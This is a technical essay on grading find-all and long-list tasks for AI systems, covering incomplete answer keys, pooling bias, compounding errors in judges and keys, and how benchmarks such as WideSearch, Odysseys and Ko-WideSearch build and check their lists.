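Suppose the true set has 50 items and the answer key has 40 of them. System A returns all 50. System B returns 38 items, all of them in the key. System C returns the key's 40 items and 10 wrong ones.

| System | Returned | In the key | F1 against the key | F1 against the true set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| B | 38 | 38 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
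| C | 50 | 40 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

B outranks A, although B missed twelve items and A missed none. A also ties with C, because a grader with only this key can't tell A's ten correct additions from C's ten wrong ones.

B would still have come first if it had returned only 33 of the key's 40 items, which are just 66% of the true set. A system that returns a share s of the key and nothing else has an F1 of 2s/(1 + s), which is higher than the perfect list's score whenever s is greater than c, the share of the true set that the key contains.

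The reversal depends on which items the key lacks. B returned none of the ten missing items, which could easily happen if B and the person who compiled the key searched the same obvious places. If B had found the missing items at the same rate as the listed ones, its precision would have dropped to c as well, and A would have stayed ahead.

In practice, better systems seem to lose more when the key misses items. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) examined 25 systems that retrieve passages and found that, on average, 17.1% of their top ten results were relevant but missing from the key. The share was higher for recent systems and for those that rewrite the query or reorder the results. A passage missing from the key lowers precision in the same way as a missing list item.

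Errors in an answer key can greatly change how systems rank. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) covers tests in which models turn questions into database queries. After a sample of one test was corrected, the new ranking of systems had a correlation of only 0.32 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. The choice of sample explains little of this change, because rankings on the uncorrected sample and the full test had a correlation of 0.85. However, the errors were wrong queries and ambiguous questions, so the result doesn't show how much missing list items would affect a ranking.

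### Pooling protects only the systems in the pool

Pooling prevents the reversal in the table if system A is in the pool, because A's ten extra items enter the key once an assessor confirms them. In 2004 the TREC pool drew on 63 runs (each one system's full set of answers) from 28 groups. Voorhees notes that the procedure was the same as in 2003, TREC's first year with significant participation in list questions.

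If a pooled key lacks items that no system found, every system's recall is too high, but by the same factor on any one question. Adding items to a pool therefore can't change how systems rank by recall on a single question, as Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*.

Missing items in the answer key can change how systems rank by F1. Suppose the pooled key has ten items. System D returns nine items, eight of them correct, and system E returns twenty, including all ten in the key. D leads by 0.84 to 0.67. If the true set has 50 items and neither system found any of the other 40, E leads by 0.29 to 0.27. A key that is too short gives short lists an advantage, even among systems that helped to build it.

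Human judgment also added a small error. Some groups submitted two runs with identical list answers, and the assessors, who saw each run separately, sometimes marked them differently. Of the 15 such pairs, seven had the same average F1, and the largest difference was 0.006. NIST left the differences in place as a measure of the error in its judging. An error of 0.006 could not have affected the order of the top two groups, which scored 0.622 and 0.486, but the groups in eighth and tenth place were only 0.003 apart.

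A system tested after the pool has closed has no such protection. *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005) tested what happens when researchers reuse TREC's pooled keys to score new systems. Each question had a single answer, and a response counted as correct only if the document cited in support was also in the key. A person answered 100 of the questions by hand, which should have given a score close to 1, but automatic scoring gave 0.53.

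Lin then took each run, removed its organisation's contributions from the key and scored the run again, as if it were new. Scores always fell, and those of the better runs fell further. The top run of 2003 dropped from 0.649 to 0.446, which would have put it in seventh place.

Comparing two new systems with each other was also risky. When Lin removed the contributions of both runs in a pair, the two runs swapped order in 230 of the 2,211 pairs from 2002. In 48 of those 230, the official scores had differed by more than 0.05, the gap that an earlier analysis had found necessary for a confident comparison.

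Lin's figures don't apply directly to list questions, because much of the material missing from the keys was supporting documents, not answers. But the gaps came from a shallow pool, to which each system had contributed only one response per question, and a shallow pool can affect lists too. An earlier study of document search, where each system contributed up to a hundred documents, found that new systems got fair scores. TREC's competitors also resembled one another. In 2001, 10 of the 36 teams relied entirely on a document ranking that NIST supplied.

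Pools built from today's AI agents have the same weakness. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used the searches of the three agents they were testing to add 3,456 entries to their lists of supporting documents. Most of these entries (86%) were found by only one of the three agents, and just 60 were found by all three. A fourth agent would probably have added many more, and the researchers acknowledge that their pool favours the three agents over new ones.

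### Why the largest key is not always the best

Voorhees argues in *Building Reusable Test Collections* that test organisers should aim for an unbiased set of correct items, not the largest possible one. Her example is a search topic with 324 relevant documents, 98 of which were among the top 100 results of a single run. One labour-saving method is to keep judging results from whichever run is currently supplying the largest number of relevant documents. On this topic, the method took a third of the answer key from that single run and neglected the others.

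The systems from the table show why bias in the key can matter more than its size. If the 40-item key were replaced with a random sample of 20 of the 50 true items, A would return all 20 plus 30 items outside the key, for an F1 of 0.57. B, which has 38 of the 50 true items, would be expected to have about 15 of the 20, for an F1 of 0.52. Both scores are far too low, but A is now ahead. B could still come first on a single question by chance, but such effects would tend to even out over many questions.

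This remedy isn't available for an open set, because nobody can draw a random sample from a true set that hasn't been listed. Voorhees says there is no known way to build a key that is guaranteed to be unbiased, or to prove that an existing key is unbiased.

### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to judge any result from a new system that nobody has judged before. Nelson and colleagues did this for search results, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. For 11 systems and four document collections, they needed about 650,000 judgments instead of the 1.9 million needed to judge each system separately. When they compared 62 ways of searching financial news at the bank JPMorganChase, they could reuse 65–80% of judgments, which made the evaluation up to 4.9 times cheaper.

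They also measured the ranking errors that the repair prevents. When they treated one family of systems as newcomers and counted its unjudged finds as wrong, 19 pairs of systems changed order across the four collections. Judging those finds necessarily removed all 19 errors, because the fully judged pool was the standard of comparison, but the count shows how much an outdated key can distort rankings.

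The repair makes the answer key depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 gave different judgments on 27% of the documents in one collection, although they ranked 89% of system pairs in the same order. A list item may also be harder to judge than a search result, because the evidence for it could be on a page the judge hasn't seen.

Adding missing items to the key also makes old scores outdated. Each new item lowers the recall of every earlier system that missed it, so someone has to recalculate the whole ranking. Voorhees gives an example from TREC-COVID, a series of search tests on coronavirus papers. Adding the second round's judgments to the first round's key moved one of the 143 first-round submissions 33 places in the ranking by precision in the top five results, although its output hadn't changed. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test on company documents, revises the key during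 scoring when the evidence warrants it. Scores from different versions of such a key aren't comparable.

It takes less work to leave unjudged items out of the score. In the earlier example, A's ten extra items would no longer count against it, and its F1 would rise to 1.00, ahead of B's 0.97. But C would also get 1.00, because nobody has judged its ten wrong items either. A system could add a hundred unjudged guesses to every list without lowering its score. Penalizing wrong items requires a second list, of items that someone has checked and found wrong, and even then any mistake not on that list would still not lower the score.

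Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, used a safer version. They re-examined the keys for 100 questions from *QUEST* and excluded from scoring only the items they had checked and judged debatable. One was the film *Elizabeth*, as an answer to a question about 1990s historical films on security and surveillance set in England. Listing it did not change a system's score. This method required people to check every candidate, and five questions were lost because they had only debatable items left.

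The third repair is to use measures designed for incomplete judgments. Graders check a random sample of the unjudged results and use it to estimate how many of them are correct. If they check 20 of 100 unjudged items and find five correct, they estimate that 25 of the 100 are correct. In document search, graders usually sample more heavily from the top of each ranking, where correct results are more common. A list answer may have no ranking, so graders would have to group items in some other way, perhaps by how many systems returned them.

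Sampling saves labour but makes each score an estimate. Voorhees reports that the estimate's quality varies widely with the sampling method, and that the resulting key may be less suitable for systems that were not in the original test. The sample comes from what the systems returned, so it can't include an item that all of them missed.

### What audits of answer keys have found

Published error rates for list keys differ greatly, partly because auditors check different things. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) report one of the lowest in *ListQA*, a test of 9,045 questions with keys taken from Wikipedia tables. They limited each key to three to ten items because they wanted to test knowledge of particular facts, not exhaustive listing. They checked 481 questions and found errors in eight, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%), mostly because of ambiguous wording. But they compared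 each key only with its source table, so they would not have noticed an item missing from the table itself.

For each question, Scales and colleagues checked the original key and all their systems' answers against the Wikipedia articles and outside sources such as IMDb. Their published corrections show that 21 of the 100 original keys contained at least one item that clearly didn't belong. For example, the key for "NBC network original films about ideologies that are set in outer space" included *Undercover with the KKK*. Twelve questions had no clearly correct answer left, including the five with only debatable items.

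They also found correct answers that the original keys lacked, and estimated that a third or more of the errors in an earlier study of these questions were faults in the key. That estimate may be somewhat high because it rests on the rise in scores after the corrections, and they had also merged passages from the same article, which made the task easier. On the other hand, their check could not find correct items that were missing from both the original key and every system's answer.

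Other audits report rates between these extremes, but none measures missing items alone. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, experts re-examined 462 questions and corrected 112, which is 24% of the questions they re-examined and 3.2% of the whole test. In 58 cases they changed the number of items requested or the set of accepted answers. An audit of *VL-DocIR* (2026), a test of finding the pages that answer a question, found faults in 54 of 800 entries, or 6.75%. The rate was 11.5% where the evidence was spread over several documents and about 5% elsewhere, which suggests that keys for multi-document questions are harder to get right.

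Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues give no overall error rate for the tests they adapted, but they found that some answer keys were incomplete from the start. One question depended on a list of Louisa May Alcott's siblings. The source listed only sisters, but they found a record of a brother who lived for two days. They changed "siblings" to "sisters" in the question, which kept the original answer of two.

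Auditors may also be unable to settle the most important cases. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) is a corrected version of a test on long documents. Its auditors fully reviewed several types of question, but not those that ask for a count or a full list, and they call the error rates for these the least trustworthy. In about 95 such questions, a capable system disagreed with the key, but the auditors couldn't prove the key wrong and left it unchanged.

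## What does each further item add to the cost and error of grading?

A long list is harder to grade than a short one, even with a complete and correct answer key. Each extra item gives the model another chance to make a mistake and the grader another fact to check, and the grader can make mistakes too.

### How small errors compound

Under exact-set match, a list fails if even one item is wrong or missing. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of getting each item right, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of getting all n items right is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 90% for 5 items and 13% for 100.

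The same formula applies to the judge model and the key. The table adds a judge that accepts 99% of correct items and a key in which 99.5% of the entries are right. Both rates are illustrative.

| Items | Model makes no mistake (98% per item) | Judge accepts every correct item (99%) | Key has no wrong entry (99.5%) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 98% | 84% |
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 90% | 49% |
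| 50 | 36% | 61% | 78% | 17% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 61% | 3% |

At these rates, a model that never made a mistake would still fail 78% of its 100-item lists because of errors in the judge's grading and in the answer key.

The judge's mistakes rarely let a bad list pass. If the judge accepts 1% of wrong items, a list with one wrong item has a 1% chance of passing, and a list with two has a 1 in 10,000 chance. F1 is much less sensitive to the judge's mistakes than pass/fail grading is. Rejecting 1% of correct items lowers F1 by about one point, whether the list has five items or five hundred.

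An unnecessary entry in the key can lower the score of a correct answer, just as a false rejection can. In the audit of *VL-DocIR*, 17 of the 54 faulty entries included a page that the answer didn't need. One of that test's measures gives credit only for finding every listed page, so a system that found all the useful pages could still count as incomplete.

### When mistakes come in groups

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a model takes 100 items from ten web pages, ten from each. It misreads 2% of pages and gets every item on a misread page wrong. Its accuracy per item is still 98%, but its chance of a flawless list is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, instead of the 13% the formula gives.

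Differences in difficulty between questions have a similar effect. A model that gets every item right on half the questions and 96% of items right on the other half also averages 98%. With 50 items per question, it would produce a flawless list 56% of the time, compared with 36% if every question were equally hard.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents work with scanned financial records, reports evidence of this clustering. Its 70 questions don't ask for lists, but each agent attempted every question three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 64.8% of attempts, and some questions were much harder for it than others. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got about 27% of the questions right all three times and failed all three attempts on about 4%. The actual figures were 45.7% and 18.6%.

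Clustering reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, and the rate of full completion falls towards zero on the longest ones, although partial scores stay high.

### WideSearch's long tables

*WideSearch* uses far longer lists than those in the table above. Its 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, ask for tables of facts from the web. The answer keys average about 1,470 cells. Only two have fewer than 100 cells, while 136 have between 100 and 1,000 and nine have more than 5,000.

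Wong and colleagues started from real users' queries, which annotators rewrote to remove ambiguities. An annotator then searched exhaustively for each answer and compiled the answer key. The team dropped questions that a model could answer completely from memory, and questions that took the annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages. For each remaining question, they collected an answer from a commercial AI system and had both the automatic grader and human experts score it. If the two scores were less than 95% similar, they revised the question and its key. When they later timed people on 100 of the questions, each question took an average of 2.33 hours and 44 web pages.

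An example in *WideSearch search results on OpenRouter* (OpenRouter, 2026) shows how the three scores for a table differ. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The question was about abortion clinics within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, and the answer key had six rows of five cells. The model found three of the clinics and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one. It returned 15 cells, of which 14 were right, for a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.47 and an F1 of 0.62. Only two rows were entirely right, so the F1 over rows was 0.44, and the table as a whole failed.

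When Wong and colleagues released the test in August 2025, the best system, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3, completed 5.1% of the tables, with an F1 over cells of 57.3%. In a later version of the paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, the best result is 7%. Ten people each worked alone on two questions, with any tools and as much time as they wanted. They completed 20% of the tables, with an F1 over cells of 82.4%.

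Wong and colleagues also let one model, Kimi K2, attempt each question up to 128 times. Counting only the best attempt on each question, the model's F1 over cells was nearly 80%, but it got fewer than 20% of the tables entirely right in any attempt. They conclude that finding individual facts is not especially hard, but getting all of them right together is.

But compounding explains only part of the low completion rate. The o3 team's cell-level precision was 67% and its recall 55%, and every model tested had lower recall than precision. Failed tables typically had many missing cells rather than a single error. Some agents gave up after one unsuccessful search. When asked for growth rates for every country in sub-Saharan Africa, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a page with the regional average and then said it couldn't provide the table.

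Scores have risen since. In OpenRouter's runs from August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest F1 over cells, at 84.0%, and completed 21 of 100 tables. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 83.4% and completed 22%. These runs covered half of the test's questions, and the models could read only excerpts from search results. Newer models or better tools may score higher.

Independent mistakes can't explain these results. If each cell had an independent 84% chance of being right, a table of 100 cells would be flawless about once in 37 million attempts. To get 21% of 1,000-cell tables entirely right, a model making independent mistakes would need an accuracy of 99.84% per cell. So the mistakes must be concentrated in some of the tables, as when a model misses one clinic and loses five cells at once.

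The share of tables completed is also a poor measure for comparing systems. With the same search engine and search budget, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.2% when graded by cell, almost 16 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, but completed 20.2% of its tables, less than one point behind. With 100 questions, a completion rate of 21% has a standard error of about four points, so completion rates can't separate the two systems on this test.

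The search tools affect the scores as much as the choice of model does. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Web$hell*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna with several other sets of tools on 100 of the questions, chosen at random. The model's F1 over cells averaged about 66%, some 17 points below OpenRouter's best figure for it. They used a lower reasoning setting and a different sample, which may account for some of the gap.

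Mistakes compound within rows as well. The team of agents in *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reached an F1 of 80.3% over cells but 56.5% over rows. In Jeong's Korean test, scores fell from 92.8% for finding the right rows to 53.7% for getting every cell in them right.

The answer keys are also long lists that people had to compile. Wong and colleagues report that several people checking one another's work can get nearly every table right, compared with 20% for people working alone. But even if only one cell in a thousand were wrong, just 61% of 500-cell keys would be free of errors, and just 23% of keys of average length. A perfect answer would fail on all the others. The same errors would lower a perfect answer's F1 over cells by only about 0.1 points, so they would be easy to overlook.

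### Counting the checks

The number of checks a grader has to make is roughly the number of items, times the attributes per item, times the pages cited per attribute. If a user asks for three laptops with their price, weight and battery life, and the model cites one page for each fact, the grader has 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 checks. For fifty laptops with two pages per fact, the grader has 50 × 3 × 2 = 300.

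An answer key removes the last factor, because the grader compares each fact with the key instead of opening the cited pages. Grading the Taylor Swift table still takes 2,665 comparisons. Fixed rules check the dates, concert names and countries, and the judge model checks the remaining 1,066 cities and venues.

The grader in *WideSearch* sends the judge a whole column at a time, replacing hundreds of short requests with one long one. This may also make the judge's mistakes less independent. If the judge applies the wrong rule for what counts as the same venue, it could get many cells in that column wrong.

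The automatic grader, which uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, agreed with human experts 98.0% of the time on a sample of 200 answers. If every disagreement were a correct cell that the judge had rejected at random, a correct table with 1,066 judged cells would almost never pass. Models do complete some tables, so either the disagreements are concentrated in particular answers or many of them are wrong cells that the judge accepted.

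### Grading only part of the list

A grader can limit the work by checking only some of the returned items, either the first K, with K fixed in advance, or a random sample. Checking the same number of items takes the same work either way, but the two methods measure different things and create different incentives for models to lengthen their lists.

| What the grader checks | Checks for 500 items with four attributes each | When one more item raises the expected score |
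|---|---|---|
| All items, scored by F1 | 2,000 | If its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1 |
| The first 30, scored by the number correct out of 30 | 120 | If it is among the first 30 and might be correct |
| A random 30, scored by precision | 120 | If it is more likely to be correct than the average item already listed |

The rule in the first row follows from the formula for F1. An extra item adds 1 to the denominator, |S| + |G|, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is correct. A model with an F1 of 0.80 should therefore include any item with more than a 40% chance of being correct. Under the second rule, items after the thirtieth don't affect the score, whether or not they are correct.

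Checking only the first K items also makes the order of the list matter. Suppose a model returns 100 items, 80 of them correct, with its highest-confidence items first. The first 30 might all be correct, for a score of 100%, even though 20 of the 100 items are wrong. A random sample has an expected precision of 80%, whatever the order.

*Inspire* (2026), which has AI agents search for earlier papers relevant to open research problems, scores only the first ten results. One of its measures gives more credit to relevant papers near the top. The best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.284 on this measure but would have scored 0.386 with the same papers in the ideal order, so their order lowered its score by about a quarter. Scoring the order is reasonable for a reading list, which people start at the top, but a request for every qualifying item usually implies no order.

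Checking a random sample of the items gives an estimate of precision with a known margin of error. If 27 of 30 sampled items are correct, the estimated precision is 90% and its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or about 5.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 97%, which is too wide to distinguish two good lists. Halving the standard error takes four times as many checks.

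The margin of error depends mainly on the size of the sample, so 30 sampled items estimate the precision of a 5,000-item list almost as well as that of a 500-item list. It also shrinks when scores are averaged over many questions. If 30 items are sampled from each of 100 lists, each with a precision of about 90%, the average has a sampling error of about half a percentage point.

The sample has to be random. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* looked for errors in the key among questions that one system had answered confidently but got no marks for. This found errors efficiently, but the paper acknowledges that only a random audit would give the error rate for the whole test.

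Sampling the returned items also doesn't measure how many items are missing. Suppose 500 items meet the condition. One model returns 50 items and another returns 500, and 90% of each list is correct. Samples from the two lists would have similar precision, although the first model's recall is 9% and the second's is 90%. The grader can multiply precision by the length of each list to estimate that the first model found 45 correct items and the second found 450, but can't tell how many items both models missed.

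If a complete key exists, the grader can also estimate recall with little work, by drawing 30 entries from the key and looking for them in the answer. But a sample can't replace exact-set match, because if a list of 100 has one wrong item, a random sample of 30 will miss it 70% of the time.

### Grading many requirements separately in Odysseys

Another way to grade a long answer is to split the task into requirements and check each one separately. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) does this for 200 long web tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products across several shops. Each task has 3 to 12 requirements, or rubric lines (1,225 in total), and a judge model decides whether the agent met each one.

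The researchers compared this method with a judge from *An Illusion of Progress?* that gives one verdict on the whole task. People labelled 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 for the separate rubric lines and 0.51 for the single verdict. According to the paper, the 0.79 covers all 1,225 lines, but 120 runs would have only about 730.

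Part of this advantage may come from how people labelled the runs. They marked each rubric line, so they and the rubric judge worked from the same list of requirements, which the other judge didn't have. Even so, the result supports asking a judge several narrow questions instead of one broad one.

The judge's mistakes compounded less than the simple formula predicts. It agreed with people on 92.3% of rubric lines. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all six lines of a typical task right only 62% of the time. But when a task passed only if every line passed, the judge and people agreed on 92.6% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.85. Mistakes may have clustered in a few runs, and some made no difference because the task had already failed on another line.

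Grading each line separately takes a lot of computation because the judge receives the agent's full list of actions and every screenshot from the run each time. Opus 4.6 averaged 81 steps per task, so with about one screenshot per step and six lines per task, the judge processes nearly 500 images per task.

However, one rubric line can cover many items. One task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, a hotel and a place to eat at each, and the cheaper way to travel between stops. A single rubric line requires the itinerary to include all 30 stadiums, each with an official game date and matchup. Giving each stadium its own line would let the judge concentrate on one date at a time, but for a run of 100 steps, the judge would have to process about 3,000 images instead of 100.

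That line is graded all or nothing, so an itinerary with 29 correct stadiums fails it, as does one with three. If the judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each stadium, it would fail a perfect itinerary 45% of the time.

The instructions for generating 80 of the hardest tasks required explicit quantities in the request and five to seven rubric lines per task, which helps explain why each line covers so much. The limit on lines restricts the number of verdicts but not the number of items, so a longer list puts more items into each line.

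Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored zero on every task that involved visiting 10 to 30 venues. They often got stuck on the first stage, such as collecting schedules. The limit of 100 steps probably contributed, since with 30 venues it allows about three steps per venue for the game, travel, hotel and food together. With 200 steps, the share of all tasks that Opus 4.6 completed perfectly rose from 44.5% to 76.5%, but tasks with many parallel items were still among its main failures.

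The stadium task at least has a known set of 30. Another task is to find the top ten banana bread recipes online "by engagement, popularity, reviews", which are three different measures. The two rubric lines printed in the paper check that the agent compared ten recipes and combined the strengths of the best three. Neither requires evidence that no other recipe is more popular, so these checks make it a fixed-number task.

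A request for the "best" knee surgeons in New York City handles this similarly by requiring exactly ten surgeons, each with an official profile page that mentions the relevant operations. GPT-5.4 met all six of the task's requirements in 93 steps.

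## When can a find-all task be graded as it stands?

A grader can look up an official list of the 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, but nobody publishes an official list of the ten most popular banana bread recipes. A grader can trust the recall score of a find-all task if the task, like the stadium one, meets five conditions.

### Five conditions

A find-all task can be graded as it stands only if an authoritative source determines which items belong on the list. The organisers of South Korea's Daejong Film Awards decide who wins, so their list of winners is complete. A list of the cafés in Seoul that serve oat milk can't be checked this way, because nobody keeps a register of them.

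The condition must also clearly separate the items that qualify from those that don't. One question in Jeong's *Ko-WideSearch* asks for every candidate with at least 1% of the vote in South Korea's 17th to 20th presidential elections, and graders can decide every case from the official results. If the question asked for the "main" candidates, one careful grader could set the cutoff at 1% and another at 10%, using the same results.

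If the answer can change, the task has to state a date. Jeong's question about Korea's low-cost airlines needs its "as of June 2026" because it also asks for each airline's fleet size, which can change. Even with the date, an agent attempting the question in December will mostly find newer figures, and Jeong accepts that such tables need regular rechecking. Wong and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing questions whose answers don't change.

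The grader must be able to tell when two entries refer to the same item. For the Taylor Swift question, Wong and colleagues identify each concert by its date, which is easier to match than the name of a venue. Software bugs fail this condition because they have no names, and two people can describe the same bug in different words. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a test in which AI agents look for bugs in 20 software projects, needed a judge model to decide whether fixing one reported bug would also fix another. In a trial with 67 matches that experts had confirmed, the judge found 65 or 66 each time it ran and added at most one false match. A good judge can therefore make up for missing names, and this one cost $5 to $8 per 1,000 reported bugs.

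Finally, independent searches have to reach the same list. Two people who look up the heads of Korea's 17 provinces and major cities elected in 2018 and in 2022 should get the same 34 results. The two annotators who looked for KAF's radio shows disagreed, a sign that no source settled which shows belonged on the list. Disagreement can also reveal a vague boundary or a missing date.

### How a source and a year make a "top five" gradable

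A request for a "top five" usually fails several of these conditions at once, but a few extra words can repair it.

| Request | What the grader still can't settle |
|---|---|
| Name the top five universities | What makes one university better than another |
| Name the top five universities for research | How to measure research |
| Name the top five in the Times Higher Education world ranking | Which year's ranking to use |
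| Name the top five in the Times Higher Education World University Rankings 2025 | Nothing, unless there is a tie for fifth place |

The grader can now open one page and compare five names, because the publisher has already scored and ranked the candidates. *Mind2Web 2*'s exception for verifiable conditions would allow this version, and some questions in *DeepSearchQA* also name their source.

The repair also changes the question from which universities are best to which universities one publisher listed as best. A model that gave a different list would get it wrong, even if there were good reasons to disagree with the ranking.

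The page that makes the task gradable may also make it too easy, because a model can copy the five names from it. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Characterizing Deep Research* that a request for all Oscar-winning films adapted from books by women looks like a research task but stops being one if a web page already has the list. Jeong deals with this by asking for facts about each member that are not on the page listing them.

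### Ko-WideSearch's three gates

An AI agent, called the builder, wrote the questions and answer keys for *Ko-WideSearch*, which Jeong published in June 2026. The builder starts from something with members, such as a television season, a dynasty, a sports league or an election. Its instructions require a "closed, finite, officially-bounded set" with an authoritative complete list, and give a target of 8 to 40 members. If the set is larger, the builder narrows the question to part of it. It then searches the Korean web and fills in a table with the members and several facts about each.

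Every table has to pass three checks, which Jeong calls gates:

- **Memory:** a model without web access tries to fill in the table. If it gets half or more of the cells right, or if the check is inconclusive, the pipeline rejects the table. This keeps the questions hard but has nothing to do with completeness.
- **Completeness:** a second agent, from a different model family, sees only the question and lists the set again. The table passes if the two lists have an F1 of at least 0.7.
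- **Facts:** another agent looks up each fact again without relying on the builder's values. If fewer than 60% of the values in a column agree, the pipeline drops the column and rewrites the question to match. At least one column of facts must survive.

The result was 228 tables with 4,262 rows and 14,560 cells of facts. The longest table has 46 rows, slightly over the target. A native Korean speaker audited a sample, but Jeong paid no outside annotators and did not formally study how well reviewers agreed.

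The scores already mentioned, 92.8 for finding the right members (Item-F1) and 53.7 for getting whole rows right (Row-F1), are from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had the highest Row-F1 of the twenty systems and got 19.3% of the tables entirely right. Claude Opus 4.7 found members slightly better, with an Item-F1 of 94.6. It got the membership substantially wrong in only 18% of the tables, but had at least one wrong fact in another 66%.

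Longer lists were not harder either. The average Row-F1 across systems was 35.4 for tables of 8 to 15 rows, 31.2 for 16 to 30 rows and 35.0 for longer ones. Jeong attributes this to many of the longest lists being sports seasons, which an agent can work through systematically.

Finding the members of these sets was the easy part, partly because of how the pipeline selected the questions. The completeness gate removed sets that a second AI agent couldn't list reasonably well. An Item-F1 of 92.8 on the remaining sets is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 would find every café in Seoul that serves oat milk.

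### What agreement between two agents can prove

The completeness gate is lenient. Suppose a set has 20 members, and the builder finds 11 of them while the second agent finds all 20. The F1 between the two lists is 2 × 11 / (11 + 20), or 0.71, so the table passes with nine members missing from its key. Most keys are probably much more complete, since the strongest systems match them so closely.

Raising the threshold would catch more gaps of this kind, but it wouldn't help when both agents miss the same members. Suppose 16 of the 20 members are well known and four are obscure. If both agents find only the 16 well-known members, their lists are identical and the F1 is 1. If the second agent finds all 20, the F1 falls to 0.89, even though the key is still missing the same four members.

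A second search helps only to the extent that the two agents miss different members. If each has a 10% chance of missing any given member and their misses are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If they always miss the same members, the chance that both miss it stays at 10%.

Language models tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, about double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. However, multiple-choice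 questions can include a tempting wrong option, and models may be less likely to omit the same items from a list.

In a closer comparison, Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) had AI reviewers search 30 programs and documents for 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors between them. Replacing one of these with a review by a model from another developer raised the figure to 56.7%, which still left over 40% of the errors undetected. This supports Jeong's choice of a different model family for the second agent, although the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model.

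In *Ko-WideSearch*, the two agents might also agree because they read the same official page. If that page omits a member, both lists will too. Agreement then shows that the question has one clear reading and that the builder copied the page correctly. But the key is complete only if the page is, so the gate can't replace an authoritative source.

### Labelled collections and questions built backwards

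Testers don't have to rely on a published list if they control the collection that the model searches. They can, for example, take documents that people have already labelled and ask for every document with a certain label. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) asks agents to find every clause of a given type among 8,306 contract clauses that legal experts had sorted. The answer key is all the clauses with that label, so nobody has to search for them. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) also uses a fixed collection, with 362 find-all questions whose answer keys link each item to evidence in the text.

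Such a key is only as complete as the labels, and small labelling errors matter more when few documents qualify. Suppose experts correctly give 400 of 8,000 clauses a certain label but overlook it on 76 (1%) of the other 7,600. The key then covers only 84% of the true set, although more than 99% of the labels are right.

A tester can also state in the question which information is complete. *ClosureBench* (2026), a reasoning test, gives the model facts and rules and, in one version of each problem, names the kinds of fact that are complete. This applies Reiter's closed-world assumption to part of the data. The grader doesn't have to verify the assumption because it is part of the problem.

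Another way is to start with a known answer and write the question afterwards. Java and colleagues call this *problem inversion* and use it for much of *LiveDRBench*, a set of 100 research tasks. For example, they take a paper that reports a material's measured properties and write a question that gives those properties and asks for the material and the paper.

This guarantees that the question has at least one correct answer, but another material might have the same properties, so the researchers check each question by hand. If they find a second answer, they either add properties to exclude it or include it in the answer key.

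Building a task from an existing list has the same weakness. Three of the *LiveDRBench* tasks ask for datasets similar to one described in the question, and their answer keys come from surveys or comparison tables in published papers. Such a table includes only the datasets its authors chose to compare, so a model could find another that fits equally well but is missing from the key.

The 20 *LiveDRBench* questions that ask for an exhaustive list start from a larger closed set instead. Java and colleagues wrote programs to collect information on regular events, such as the Olympics and film awards. Each question requires a model to examine about 80 to 140 candidates and keep the 8 to 30 that meet every criterion. This reduces the conflict between grading and difficulty, because the full set of candidates is known but no single page has the answer. The questions were still hard for 2025 systems,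 the best of which, OpenAI's Deep Research, had 81% precision and 53% recall.

Dates still matter because the correct list can change. One of these questions asks for animated films with a score of at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and a new review can push a film below 95%.

Java and colleagues checked every answer from the systems they tested and added the correct ones that their keys lacked. This method, called pooling, puts later systems at a disadvantage.

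### Planted items, and real ones that nobody planted

A tester can also plant the items. Someone who inserts five bugs into a program has a complete list of the inserted bugs and can measure exactly what share of them a model finds. But the program may already have had other bugs, and a model that reports one of these has done what the user wanted. In Song's experiment, a report that matched none of the planted errors lowered the reviewer's precision, even if it described a real fault.

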